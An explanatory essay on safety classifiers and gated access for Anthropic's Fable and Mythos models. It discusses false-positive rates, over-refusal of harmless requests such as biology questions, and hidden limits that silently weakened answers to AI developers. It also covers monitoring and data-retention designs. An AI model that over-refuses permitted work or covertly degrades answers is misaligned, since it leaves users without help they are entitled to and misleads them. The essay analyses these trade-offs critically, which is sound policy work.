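| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All requests | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The filter is right about 99% of all requests, yet 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. In general, if p is the share of requests that are attacks, s the share of attacks the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocks, then:

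Harmless share of blocked requests = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + sp]

Catching the last attack would barely change the result. Cutting the wrongful blocks by 60% would help the people affected, but about 98% of blocked requests would still be harmless. Half of the blocked requests would be attacks only if the filter wrongly blocked about 1 in 10,000 harmless requests.

So users can be right that the filter keeps blocking innocent people even if the filter is excellent. Its value depends on how much harm each mistake does. In the example, the filter blocks 101 harmless requests for each attack it stops. That is worthwhile if the attack would have shut down a hospital and the other 101 people get a slightly weaker answer, but not if the filter stopped a simple exploit that any other model would write, as in Amazon's report.

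Anthropic's safety margin worsens the ratio by design, and Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier model. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months while it refined the biology classifier. Releasing the model sooner was clearly better for someone who wanted help with a legal contract, but for a biologist, an almost total block on biology was not much better than a delay.

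### Small and foreign defenders

When a gate admits only selected defenders, the others face the same attackers with weaker tools. In a May 2026 letter, the office of US Representative Latta asked the National Cyber Director for a plan to expand controlled access for trusted defenders (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 asked Anthropic for something similar when it released its Fable 5 model, according to Poireault (2026).

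Anthropic has responded by adding more ways to get access, such as Defense Access for individual researchers and Claude Security's scans for large companies. Neither does much for a small business with no security staff, which can only wait for its suppliers to fix their products. It probably couldn't have used Mythos well anyway, so a gate may hurt it more by slowing down its suppliers than by excluding it.

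Defenders outside the United States have a further problem, because Anthropic's willingness to admit them is not enough. In June it announced that Glasswing would expand to more than 15 countries, but in September Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organizations while Anthropic worked with the government on wider access. Officials can argue that each foreign partner gives hostile states another possible route to the model. But the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the United States needs its allies to be well defended. It gives the example of Japan, where US military bases depend on local power, water and communications. A delay in protecting a Japanese power company could therefore harm American security.

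### Who decides what counts as legitimate?

A developer that grants access also decides whose work is legitimate, and its commercial interests may affect the decision. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with limits on helping people develop advanced AI models and didn't tell users when the limits applied. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic first defended the practice, then apologized and made the limits visible, according to Fortune (2026). A hidden limit is worse than an open refusal because the user may rely on a deliberately weakened answer. The limits applied to people doing the same kind of work as Anthropic, so a competitor could reasonably doubt that safety was the only motive.

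The usual reply is that somebody has to decide and the developer knows the model best. Government decisions can also cause problems when there are no published criteria, as with the June controls. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order had a very weak legal basis. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. If that law covered access as well as release, it would also limit the company's own discretion.

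### Privacy

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable and Mythos changed little for ordinary subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already retained. It mattered more to businesses, such as banks and law firms with confidential material, that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because doing so would have meant handing over its secret questions.

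Anthropic has fairly strong reasons for retaining usage records. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that some attacks involve several accounts, and that a stolen login is hard to spot without a record of normal use. Records also help the company find and correct wrongful blocks, so retaining less could make its filters less accurate.

Both main developers have tried to keep the monitoring without holding readable data. Under Anthropic's system, a business can store its records in its cloud account under its own encryption keys. Software checks the records for signs of misuse and sends any warning to the business, whose own staff investigate. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a comparable system in August. OpenAI's software, however, sends a narrow warning signal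 to OpenAI itself, without the underlying conversation.

Anthropic's version is well suited to a bank with a stolen password or a dishonest employee. It would do less against a front company set up by criminals, because the company would be investigating itself, so Anthropic still has to choose eligible customers carefully. The benefit also goes mainly to large companies. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers.

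### Driving users to less guarded products

Some legitimate users who keep running into a filter will go elsewhere. A programmer whose debugging session gets blocked can switch to a competitor's model or to an open-weight one with no monitoring. Some had a practical reason to leave Fable, which passed 22.0% of Agents' Last Exam with its blocks included, compared with 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When Fable's safeguards did not intervene, it did better than Opus.

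Nobody seems to have published figures on how many legitimate users have left because of blocks. If many leave, the developer loses their business and some of its ability to catch misuse, because it sees less of what people are doing with AI. Defenders who switch may also get worse help, which is the opposite of what the gate is meant to achieve. Passing blocked requests to Opus is a sensible response, since it gives users a reason to stay.

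Developers may also make their models less useful to avoid trouble. After the June order, security experts told Axios that companies might remove abilities that defenders rely on. Moussouris thought that any fix for Amazon's finding would make the model less useful for defence. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws, which suggests that Anthropic, at least, has since moved the other way.

### Compared with blocked spreadsheets

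Blocking macros disrupted businesses too, enough for Microsoft to pause the rollout in July 2022. But the disruption was easier to predict, because Office blocks macros based on where a file came from. An IT department could work out in advance which spreadsheets would stop working and put them in a trusted folder. Fable's classifiers block requests based on what they are about, and Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so a task that used to work may suddenly be blocked.

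Microsoft also raised p in the earlier calculation by blocking macros only in files from the internet, where attacks were much more common than among the spreadsheets colleagues send each other. AI developers can do something similar by exempting verified security staff, whose harmless requests look most like attacks. They can't narrow the remaining traffic as precisely, because criminals use the same chat window as everyone else.

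A wrongly blocked macro can cause more trouble than a wrongly blocked request, because the spreadsheet may not work at all until someone unblocks it, while a Fable user usually gets an answer from Opus straight away. However, users can fix the spreadsheet themselves but must rely on Anthropic to fix the classifier. Anthropic's central control lets it correct mistakes quickly, but it also meant that a single government order could take Fable away from all its users in one evening, whereas Microsoft's customers had months to prepare for the macro block.
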